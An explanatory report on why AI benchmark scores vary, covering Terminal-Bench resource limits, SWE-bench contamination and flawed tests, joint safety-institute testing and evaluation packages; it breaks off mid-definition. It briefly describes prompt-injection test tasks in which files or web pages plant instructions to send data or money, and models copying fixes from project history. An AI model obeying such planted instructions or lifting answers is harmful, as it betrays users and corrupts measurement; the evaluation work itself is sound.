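The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. Software that runs containers uses two memory settings, a guaranteed allocation that is reserved in advance and a kill limit at which the system shuts the container down. The benchmark recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic's system used it for both settings. A task with 4 gigabytes was therefore guaranteed that amount, but a momentary rise above it ended the run. The official leaderboard followed the same specification but used a cloud company whose system tolerated such spikes.

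Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Hardware limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, at the recommended figures | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended figures | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
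| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended figures, prevented crashes but did not clearly raise the success rate. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. Above three times, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain would remain unexplained.

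Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits let the agent use methods that are impossible under tight ones. One task requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing many data science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs very little memory. The limit therefore determines which approach succeeds, and a developer can raise its model's score by renting bigger machines.

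The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models but varied in size. Anthropic saw signs of it in other developers' models but did not test them rigorously. Anthropic also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems that need less memory, ten times each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The six-point effect was therefore found for one model on one benchmark, and there is little basis for using it to correct other developers' scores.

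### Setting the limits for version 4.0

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, with a gap wide enough to absorb spikes but small enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. For version 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended figures met this condition.

The Terminal-Bench team used the same method for version 4.0, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's account of the experiment, ran the calibration. The team first ran the tasks with ample spare capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Anthropic had suggested a lower ceiling for version 2.0, one that kept scores close to those under strict enforcement. The version 4.0 limits should be high enough that more hardware no longer helps, so the test gives less of an advantage to agents that use resources sparingly. Either approach can support a fair comparison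 if everyone adopts it.

However, the version number doesn't enforce the choice. Harbor's *Managing Resources* shows that a task file holds a single memory figure. The tester decides whether Harbor treats it as a reservation, a ceiling, both or neither, or uses the cloud provider's default, and can replace the figure when starting the run. Two developers who both report version 4.0.0 may therefore have used different limits.

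Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length. A model that refuses more tasks can therefore score lower on a test meant to measure ability.

### Time limits and the speed of the server

Under a time limit, a model's score depends partly on the speed of the servers that run it. Suppose an agent has to write 200,000 tokens to finish a task. This takes 67 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 133 minutes at 25, so with a two-hour limit, the same model passes only on the faster server.

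Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for up to about 68% with some harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another under the standard time limit, but the gap closed when both had more time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The differences in the standard scores therefore mostly reflected how fast the model worked in each harness rather than how capable it was.

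Speeds vary between companies that host the same open model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that delays on the slowest requests differed by a factor of 2.9. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that delays differed by a factor of up to 68 across a wider set of models and tasks. A tester can't avoid this by always choosing the developer's own service, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that those services weren't always the fastest.

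With eight hours per task, the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time on Terminal-Bench, though Sonnet 5 sometimes still does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run.

### Content from the internet

Version 2.0 used fixed container images, but its tasks could still download things. By May 2026, outside packages or services that nine of the tasks relied on had changed (Terminal-Bench, 2026). One task in version 1.0 required agents to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

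Developers sometimes repair such tasks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in which the two models' developer updated outside packages. The developer also added automatic retries for unreliable services. Package libraries limit downloads, and a team that runs many containers at once soon reaches those limits. These repairs are sensible, and the report discloses them, but a developer using the original files would run a slightly different test under the same version number.

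Since version 3.0, agents have had open access to the internet, with an instruction not to look for solutions to the task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's reviewers, mentions that the new version pins more of the container images. The web can still change between runs, so an agent tested in December could find a page that didn't exist in September.

### The same model on different hosts

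An open model has the same weights on every host, so differences between hosts must come from how they run it. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The best hosts scored around 80%, and two scored below 40%. The gaps were much smaller among the 19 services in *Token Arena*, which differed by 4.8 points on its overall measure of quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found that accuracy could differ by tens of points on harder tasks, and that a higher price didn't predict better accuracy.

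The poor results seem to come from a minority of hosts. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, which publishes model comparisons, regularly runs the same tests on each host and on its own copy of the model. In August 2026, most hosts matched its copy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The lowest-scoring ones produced roughly half as many tokens per task, which suggests that they had cut answers short or reduced the model's reasoning. Other possible causes include compressed weights (quantization) and different default settings.

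An outsider can't always tell whether a host's output differs because of a fault or a harmless choice. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a local copy, using about 500,000 tokens per host. Three hosts diverged more than the others, which either heavy quantization or different prompt formatting could explain.

Even a careful host has to choose a program to run the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested several programs and found that the choice often changed accuracy by several points. The models kept the same order in 19 of 20 comparisons because their scores were far apart. Scores at the top of a leaderboard are usually much closer, so the choice of program could change the order there.

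### Identical requests, different answers

At each step a language model gives every candidate token i a number zᵢ, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) states how the temperature T turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the candidate with the highest number, and the model should always give the same answer. In practice, the numbers shift slightly between identical requests. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny shift can change the choice and all the text that follows. An agent may then start with a different command and take a different route through the task.

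*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeatedly sent models identical prompts at temperature zero and still got varying outputs. It also cites earlier work in which a model on a local machine was deterministic once the researchers controlled the batch size and other settings, while commercial services added variation.

Some services ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for the company's reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. A tester could therefore report a temperature of zero in good faith even though the server never applied it.

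Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model to use as a reference. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* offers a partial substitute. Testers request the model's token probabilities at different times and test statistically whether they have changed, which works only if the service reveals them. According to Anthropic, developers can reserve hardware for their own evaluations to avoid slow periods, which outside testers can't easily do. Its staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they haven't measured the effect. They suggest running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days.

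## SWE-bench Verified: one public benchmark, reported differently by each developer

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to solve by changing a project's code. After OpenAI released it in August 2024, developers routinely included their scores on it when they announced new models. As with Terminal-Bench, the tasks run in containers, and anyone can download the tests. But developers mostly published scores from their own systems, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set up the test differently.

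### Where the 500 tasks came from

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from a user's report of a bug or missing feature, called an issue, that the project has since dealt with. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the agent changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the agent has broken nothing else. The agent never sees the tests and has to pass all of them.

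The projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so many tests required details that were not in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company and the benchmark's creators tried to remove tasks with such tests. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped a task if any of the three raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The team chose 500 of the rest and wrote a new harness that runs the tests in Docker containers.

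OpenAI's GPT-4o had a best score of 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified set contains a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

### What each developer ran

| Developer and models | Tasks | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
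| Anthropic: Claude 4 models to Opus 4.5 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off; average of 5 runs for Opus 4.5 |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 runs |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning, average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI: o3-mini and later models | 477 | Average of 4 runs, where OpenAI gave details |
| Google: Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 runs |

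Accounts differ on which tools were used for the result in the first row. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it said it had dropped a planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used along with the command line and the file editor. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, mentions only the command line and the file editor for this benchmark, and connects the planning tool with a different test.

The number of runs matters least for a fair comparison, because averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Changing the reasoning setting can shift the score itself. Anthropic's published score fell by 0.1 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but the older model ran with reasoning off and the newer one with it on, so readers can't tell from the two scores whether the model improved. OpenAI gave two scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which the software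 developer Simon Willison quotes as 76.5% at the "high" reasoning level and 77.9% at "xhigh".

Some headline scores also come from a different procedure. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by the coding-tool maker Verdent, lists Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2% normally and 82.0% with parallel compute, in which the model makes several attempts and a selection step picks one. The lower figure is the relevant one for a customer who gets one attempt per problem.

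Developers also decide which models to report scores for. OpenAI published a SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.2, but *State of Benchmarks* points out that the company reported none a week later when it launched GPT-5.2-Codex, a version built for coding.

Anthropic's launch posts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 show the scores in a chart and leave the method to an appendix. Other people then copy the numbers. ForgeCode, another maker of coding tools, lists these five together:

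| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 63.2% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 69.1% |
| OpenAI | Codex 1 | 72.1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | 72.7% |

*Evaluation Cards*, a paper on how to report test results, complains more generally that published scores often lack the context needed to compare them.

### What the missing tasks could change

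Suppose a developer runs 477 of the 500 tasks and its model solves 358, or 75.1%. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.6% (358 of 500), if it had failed the other 23 tasks, to 76.2% (381 of 500), if it had solved them all.

The same calculation for o3, which scored 69.1% on the 477 tasks OpenAI tested, gives a range of 65.9% to 70.5% on the full set. Even the top of that range is below Sonnet 4's 72.7%, so the missing tasks can't explain the gap. If OpenAI also left out 23 tasks for Codex 1, its 72.1% could be anything from 68.8% to 73.4% on the full set, and it might have beaten Sonnet 4.

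The extremes are unlikely, though, because developers usually drop tasks for technical reasons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, some tests need network access, and some versions of the code conflict with their required packages. OpenAI omitted tasks because of infrastructure problems like these. Epoch AI runs 484 tasks and calculated that leaving out the others would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the example above, a model that solved the missing tasks at its usual rate would solve about 17 of them and score 75.0%.

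Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how the choice of denominator changes published scores. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives 63.7% on the 489 tasks that Anthropic could run. Beecom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3 7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before Openai* gives 62.3%, which is the same result if the 11 missing tasks count as failures. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* gives 70.3%, which can't be a recount of the same run because solving all 11 missing tasks would have raised the score to only 64.5%.

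This problem is easy to fix if the developer that ran only 477 tasks publishes the list. A competitor that runs all 500 can then calculate its own score on those 477 without running anything again.

### The same agent, ten times

Two developers could use all the same settings and still get different scores by chance. In 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found scores moving by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They tested three open models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

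The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. In its Claude 4 launch post, Anthropic reported 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, a difference of one task in 500.

One pair of runs shows how such differences arise. The model was asked to add a feature to Django, a package for building websites, with the temperature set to zero. It wrote the same 93 tokens both times, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

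Lowering the temperature doesn't eliminate the variation between runs, and it can reduce the score. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same harness, and its ten scores at zero still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. For another model, Devstral-2, temperature made no significant difference.

More runs do help. If σ is the standard deviation of a single pass and Δ is the true gap between two agents, the number of passes that each agent needs is roughly

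n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 9 passes and a 1-point gap takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also report. Turning the formula round, four passes each, OpenAI's usual number, are enough for a gap of about 3 points. Anthropic's 25 would be enough for about 1.2 points if both developers did that many. The formula covers only the chance variation on these 500 tasks. It doesn't address whether the tasks represent software work in general.

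These numbers may not carry over to the strongest closed models, which the study didn't include. The spread also varies between agents. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes six passes by a GPT-4 agent on an easier subset of the original benchmark. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each pass, but it solved a different set of tasks each time, and it solved 32.7% of all the tasks at least once.

Averages hide that kind of inconsistency, so Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two further metrics. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. For a task that the agent solved in c of m runs:

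pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A task solved in 6 of 10 runs has a pass@5 of 100%, because any five runs must include a success, and a pass^5 of 2.4%. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used to train it, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. For a safety test the second kind of metric may matter more, since a model that refuses a dangerous request four times out of five has still answered it once.

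A container can't remove this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run, yet the same model's score on one task ranged from 0% to 68% of the points.

The choice of harness affected scores far more than chance did. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the researchers' own simple harness and 34.9% in the other, at the same temperature and on the same tasks.

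### Tests that reject correct answers

Progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, with the best published score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, to have serious flaws in the tests or the description:

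- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions, so a working solution with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once. The task describes one of them and tests all three.
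- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, because a strong model had trouble with them. Faulty tests cause failures, so this group probably contains more faulty tests than the other 362 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the unreviewed tasks may include others.

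Epoch AI had separately estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strictly reviewers judge them. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a programmer should have inferred an unstated requirement from the project's conventions.

If all 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later averaged 93.9%, so it must have solved more than 50 of the 82 in a typical run. Some of the flaws may have been less serious than the reviewers thought, or the model may have guessed the conventions well or seen the answers.

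### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on text from the internet were likely to have seen these tasks. In the 2026 audit, it reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1.

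To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the tests and the original programmer's fix, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much the answers revealed. For the strongest examples, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

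For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the fix or the wording of the description. Gemini reproduced the exact code change when given little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of tasks for each model, which readers would need to compare them. The ranking would still be correct if contamination had raised every score equally, but if it raised one model's score by 8 points and another's by 2, the first could lead by 6 points without being any better.

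OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised others to do the same. The Decoder pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals' models look better than they are. However, anyone can check the examples of memorised fixes, and one of them comes from OpenAI's own model.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and 731 public items. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong.

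OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks. In the other, five engineers checked each flagged task independently of the agents and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

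Some flaws in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete fix pass. The engineers and the agents differed most on this flaw, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Other flaws lower scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

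In June, Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents with a test from the company Datacurve, because some models copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. With that one change, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

### Publishing the items or hiding them

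Outsiders could find these faults only because the tasks, tests and original fixes were public. Epoch AI could estimate the error rate itself, and anyone who doubts OpenAI's verdict on a particular task can read the test. But every company that collects training data from the internet can also collect the answers.

Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard come with an audit trail containing audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could cover the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not list as flawed. This would avoid the known faults in the tests, but models may have memorised those 418 tasks too.

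Hiding the benchmark would not have kept its answers secret, because the fixes were already in public projects. GPT-5.2 could have learned about "edit_only" from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI suggests protecting published items with passwords and adding canary strings, which are distinctive text that lets developers find test items in their training data and remove them. It prefers tasks that experts write privately for new tests. In GDPval, its test of professional work, trained reviewers also grade the results.

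Keeping benchmark tasks private makes them harder for models to memorise but also makes mistakes in them harder to find. After three software developers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 tasks were still flawed, and identifying them took another round of reviews with at least six engineers per task. A company with a private safety test would have to do that work alone, unless it let outside testers hold the tasks and run them on every company's models.

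## The same test run by different software and different institutes

Government institutes are obvious candidates for outside testers. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tried to get matching results from the same model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes this as a trial of joint testing, so it didn't matter much that at least two of the three public benchmarks used were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

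### An error and a difference of purpose

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples before each problem, had the model reason step by step, and required an exact match with the reference answer. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore recorded a score of 89.9% and the US recorded 96.4%.

The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software parsed the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how many tokens the model could write. Either can make a correct answer count as wrong. If the model ends with "she pays $1,250" and the reference answer is 1250, a parser that doesn't remove the dollar sign and comma finds no match. If the limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning, there is no final answer to extract. After the fix, Singapore's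 score was 96.2%.

| Institute | GSM8K | Prompt on SQuAD2.0 | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should recognise this instead of inventing one. The F1 score gives partial credit:

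F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and R (recall) is the share of the reference's words that the model's answer contains. If the reference is "Isaac Newton" and the model writes "Sir Isaac Newton", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A model can therefore lose points through wordiness alone, and instructions that specify the form of the answer can win them back.

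On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score, and the US spent extra time improving its own. The UK's 73.3% is closer to what people get when they simply ask, while the US's 82.7% is closer to what the model can do with a refined prompt. Neither score is wrong, but their average would measure neither of these things. The 89.9% on GSM8K was wrong, because all three institutes meant to measure the same thing and the software miscounted.

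You can't tell from the size of a gap which kind it is. Singapore and the US were 6.5 points apart on GSM8K before the repair and 5.2 points apart on SQuAD2.0. The institutes could tell the difference because they had written down their choices and could read one another's transcripts. They discussed agreeing on methods in advance for future tests. For SQuAD2.0, they found it more informative to report the spread of scores across several prompts than a single number.

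A third benchmark, MMMLU, covers 14 languages, and only the US ran it. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US used English reasoning examples for every language, so those examples may explain part of the gap.

### Grader models and human annotators

The network had moved on to testing agents by its third exercise, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity.

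Singapore's half used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks came mostly from public benchmarks, and the agents worked with simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger, which the agent had to ignore. In a third group the risk was less obvious. For example, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them included a password.

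Singapore ran two agents, models A and B, on all the tasks with Moonshot, its own testing software. This removed differences in setup between the institutes and left grading as the main difficulty. Two other language models, C and D, graded each agent's steps and final output. The institutes then had people grade the same material in their own languages. The main grading sheet did not include the verdicts from C and D.

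In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, grader model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and grader model D on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the grader models classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began carrying out a harmful request, then paused to ask a question. The human annotators counted this as a failure, but some of the grader models passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

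The disagreement rate alone doesn't determine how wrong a score is. Suppose human annotators mark 72 of 156 tasks as passed, or 46%, and a grader model disagrees with them on 36 tasks. If the model passed all 36 and the annotators failed them, the model's score is 108 out of 156, or 69%. If the disagreements cancel out, its score is 46%, the same as the annotators', despite 36 mistakes.

The graders were usually too lenient, but not always. In Mandarin Chinese, both were stricter than people. In Farsi, model D was mostly lenient about fraud, but it was too strict about information leaks more often than too lenient. Developers who use such a grader on a private test can't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. They would need a sample of human judgements for each language and type of risk.

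Human annotators also disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to judge. These choices can change a published pass rate. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi and 60% in the chapter on French. Different denominators could explain this, since 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60.1% of 148, but Seah and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

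The test also had a validity problem, because the same lack of skill could raise an agent's pass rate in malicious tasks and lower it in harmless ones. In tests for information leaks, model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, suspects that the agent was simply worse at following the malicious instructions in that language, and expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. In harmless tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools. France's institute recommends a separate pass rate for each group of tasks.

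### What the settings changed

For the cybersecurity half, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models, E and F, hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Forty came from Cybench, which is aimed at professionals, and 79 from Intercode, which turned out to be much easier. The teams began with common settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python and shell commands. They then changed one setting at a time.

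| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures, model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts, up to ten | Uncertainty fell until the fifth attempt, then levelled off |
| Two alternative prompts | No significant effect |
| Python or shell tool removed | No significant effect on success, far more tokens used |

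The "no significant effect" in the fourth row does not rule out differences that would matter on a leaderboard. Model E solved an average of 67.5% of the Intercode tasks with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with one of the alternatives. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide, even with ten attempts per task.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while model F's remained stable. (The report's key findings and UK AISI's summary attribute the decline to model F, but the detailed analysis consistently shows it for E.) The two models also had different sampling filters. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens, and from those that together made up 95% of the probability, while model E had no such filter. Because this filter removes the least likely tokens at any temperature, it may explain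 F's stability. Readers of a results table that listed only the temperature would think the two models had run under the same conditions.

To test the effect of the token limit, the teams reused existing runs. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, then counted how many would still have succeeded under a lower limit. Most gains came well before 1 million tokens. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget hardly helped, so it was probably repeating itself. The limit might matter more for a stronger model, which an evaluator can check with the same calculation.

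Removing the Python tool had little effect because the agents ran Python from the command line instead. This took about 13 times as many tokens for model E on Intercode and 120 times as many for model F, so a team with a tight token limit could have found a large drop in the score.

### Tasks that the environment broke

Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. Intercode's Task 7 requires a file from the internet. Both agents failed it ten times out of ten because the test machine couldn't find the server's address, although the file opened normally in a browser. The instruction for Task 79 mentions a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file is actually named "encrypt.py". In the example that Seah and colleagues examined, this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

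To see how common such problems were, the teams searched the logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable". They found signs of a faulty environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of model F's. A capable agent could still have solved many of these tasks in another way, so the faults may not have caused all of those failures. Model F also gave up much more readily than model E, and a faulty environment lowers an agent's score more if the agent stops at the first error message.

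The teams also used a language model to scan the Intercode logs. It flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the agents usually failed, and in very few of those they usually solved, so some of the "hard" tasks may have been hard only because the connection was missing. Seah and colleagues note that the scan makes mistakes. They recommend checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly break. But if two institutes exclude different tasks, their scores will have different denominators, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

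### One model in three packages

Evaluators rarely write a harness from scratch. UK AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source package that sends a benchmark's items to a model, handles errors, records the outputs and scores them. Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness do similar work for language models. All three include ready-made versions of well-known benchmarks. A system card may give a benchmark's name and the usual settings without naming the package the developer used.

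*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested what difference the package makes. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in all three packages with nominally the same configuration: 300 items, no worked examples, no random sampling, and 16-bit weights. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes.

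| Package | What it compares on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | The probability of each answer's full text | 46.0% | not included |
| HELM | The probability of each answer joined to the question | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | The probability of the letters A, B, C and D | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The range of scores across packages is 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. Li and colleagues explain that the packages score different things. lm-evaluation-harness chooses the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, while two such tokens give 0.25. The text of a familiar misconception may also be more probable than that of a careful correction.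 Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares only the probabilities of the letters, so long answers are not at a disadvantage.

Each package drew its own 300 items, so the two may have used different ones. If the draws were random, that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 46.0% and 67.7%, which is more than five times its standard error of about 4 points by the simple formula. The packages also format prompts differently, and Li and colleagues couldn't separate the causes without rewriting the benchmarks inside each package.

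This comparison is a case study of one model, using package versions mostly from 2024. It still shows that reporting the benchmark, the model and the usual settings is not enough for another team to reproduce a score. The other team also needs the package's name and version, and the package's own definition of the benchmark.

### The flip rate

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used a single harness of their own and measured how often changing the settings reversed which of two models scored higher. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks, using 48 configurations for most of them. In 36 of these, the model wrote out an answer, and the configurations covered every combination of four prompts, three sampling settings and three numbers of worked examples. In the other 12, the harness compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which involves no sampling,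 so only the prompt and the number of examples varied.

For models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the total. The flip rate is

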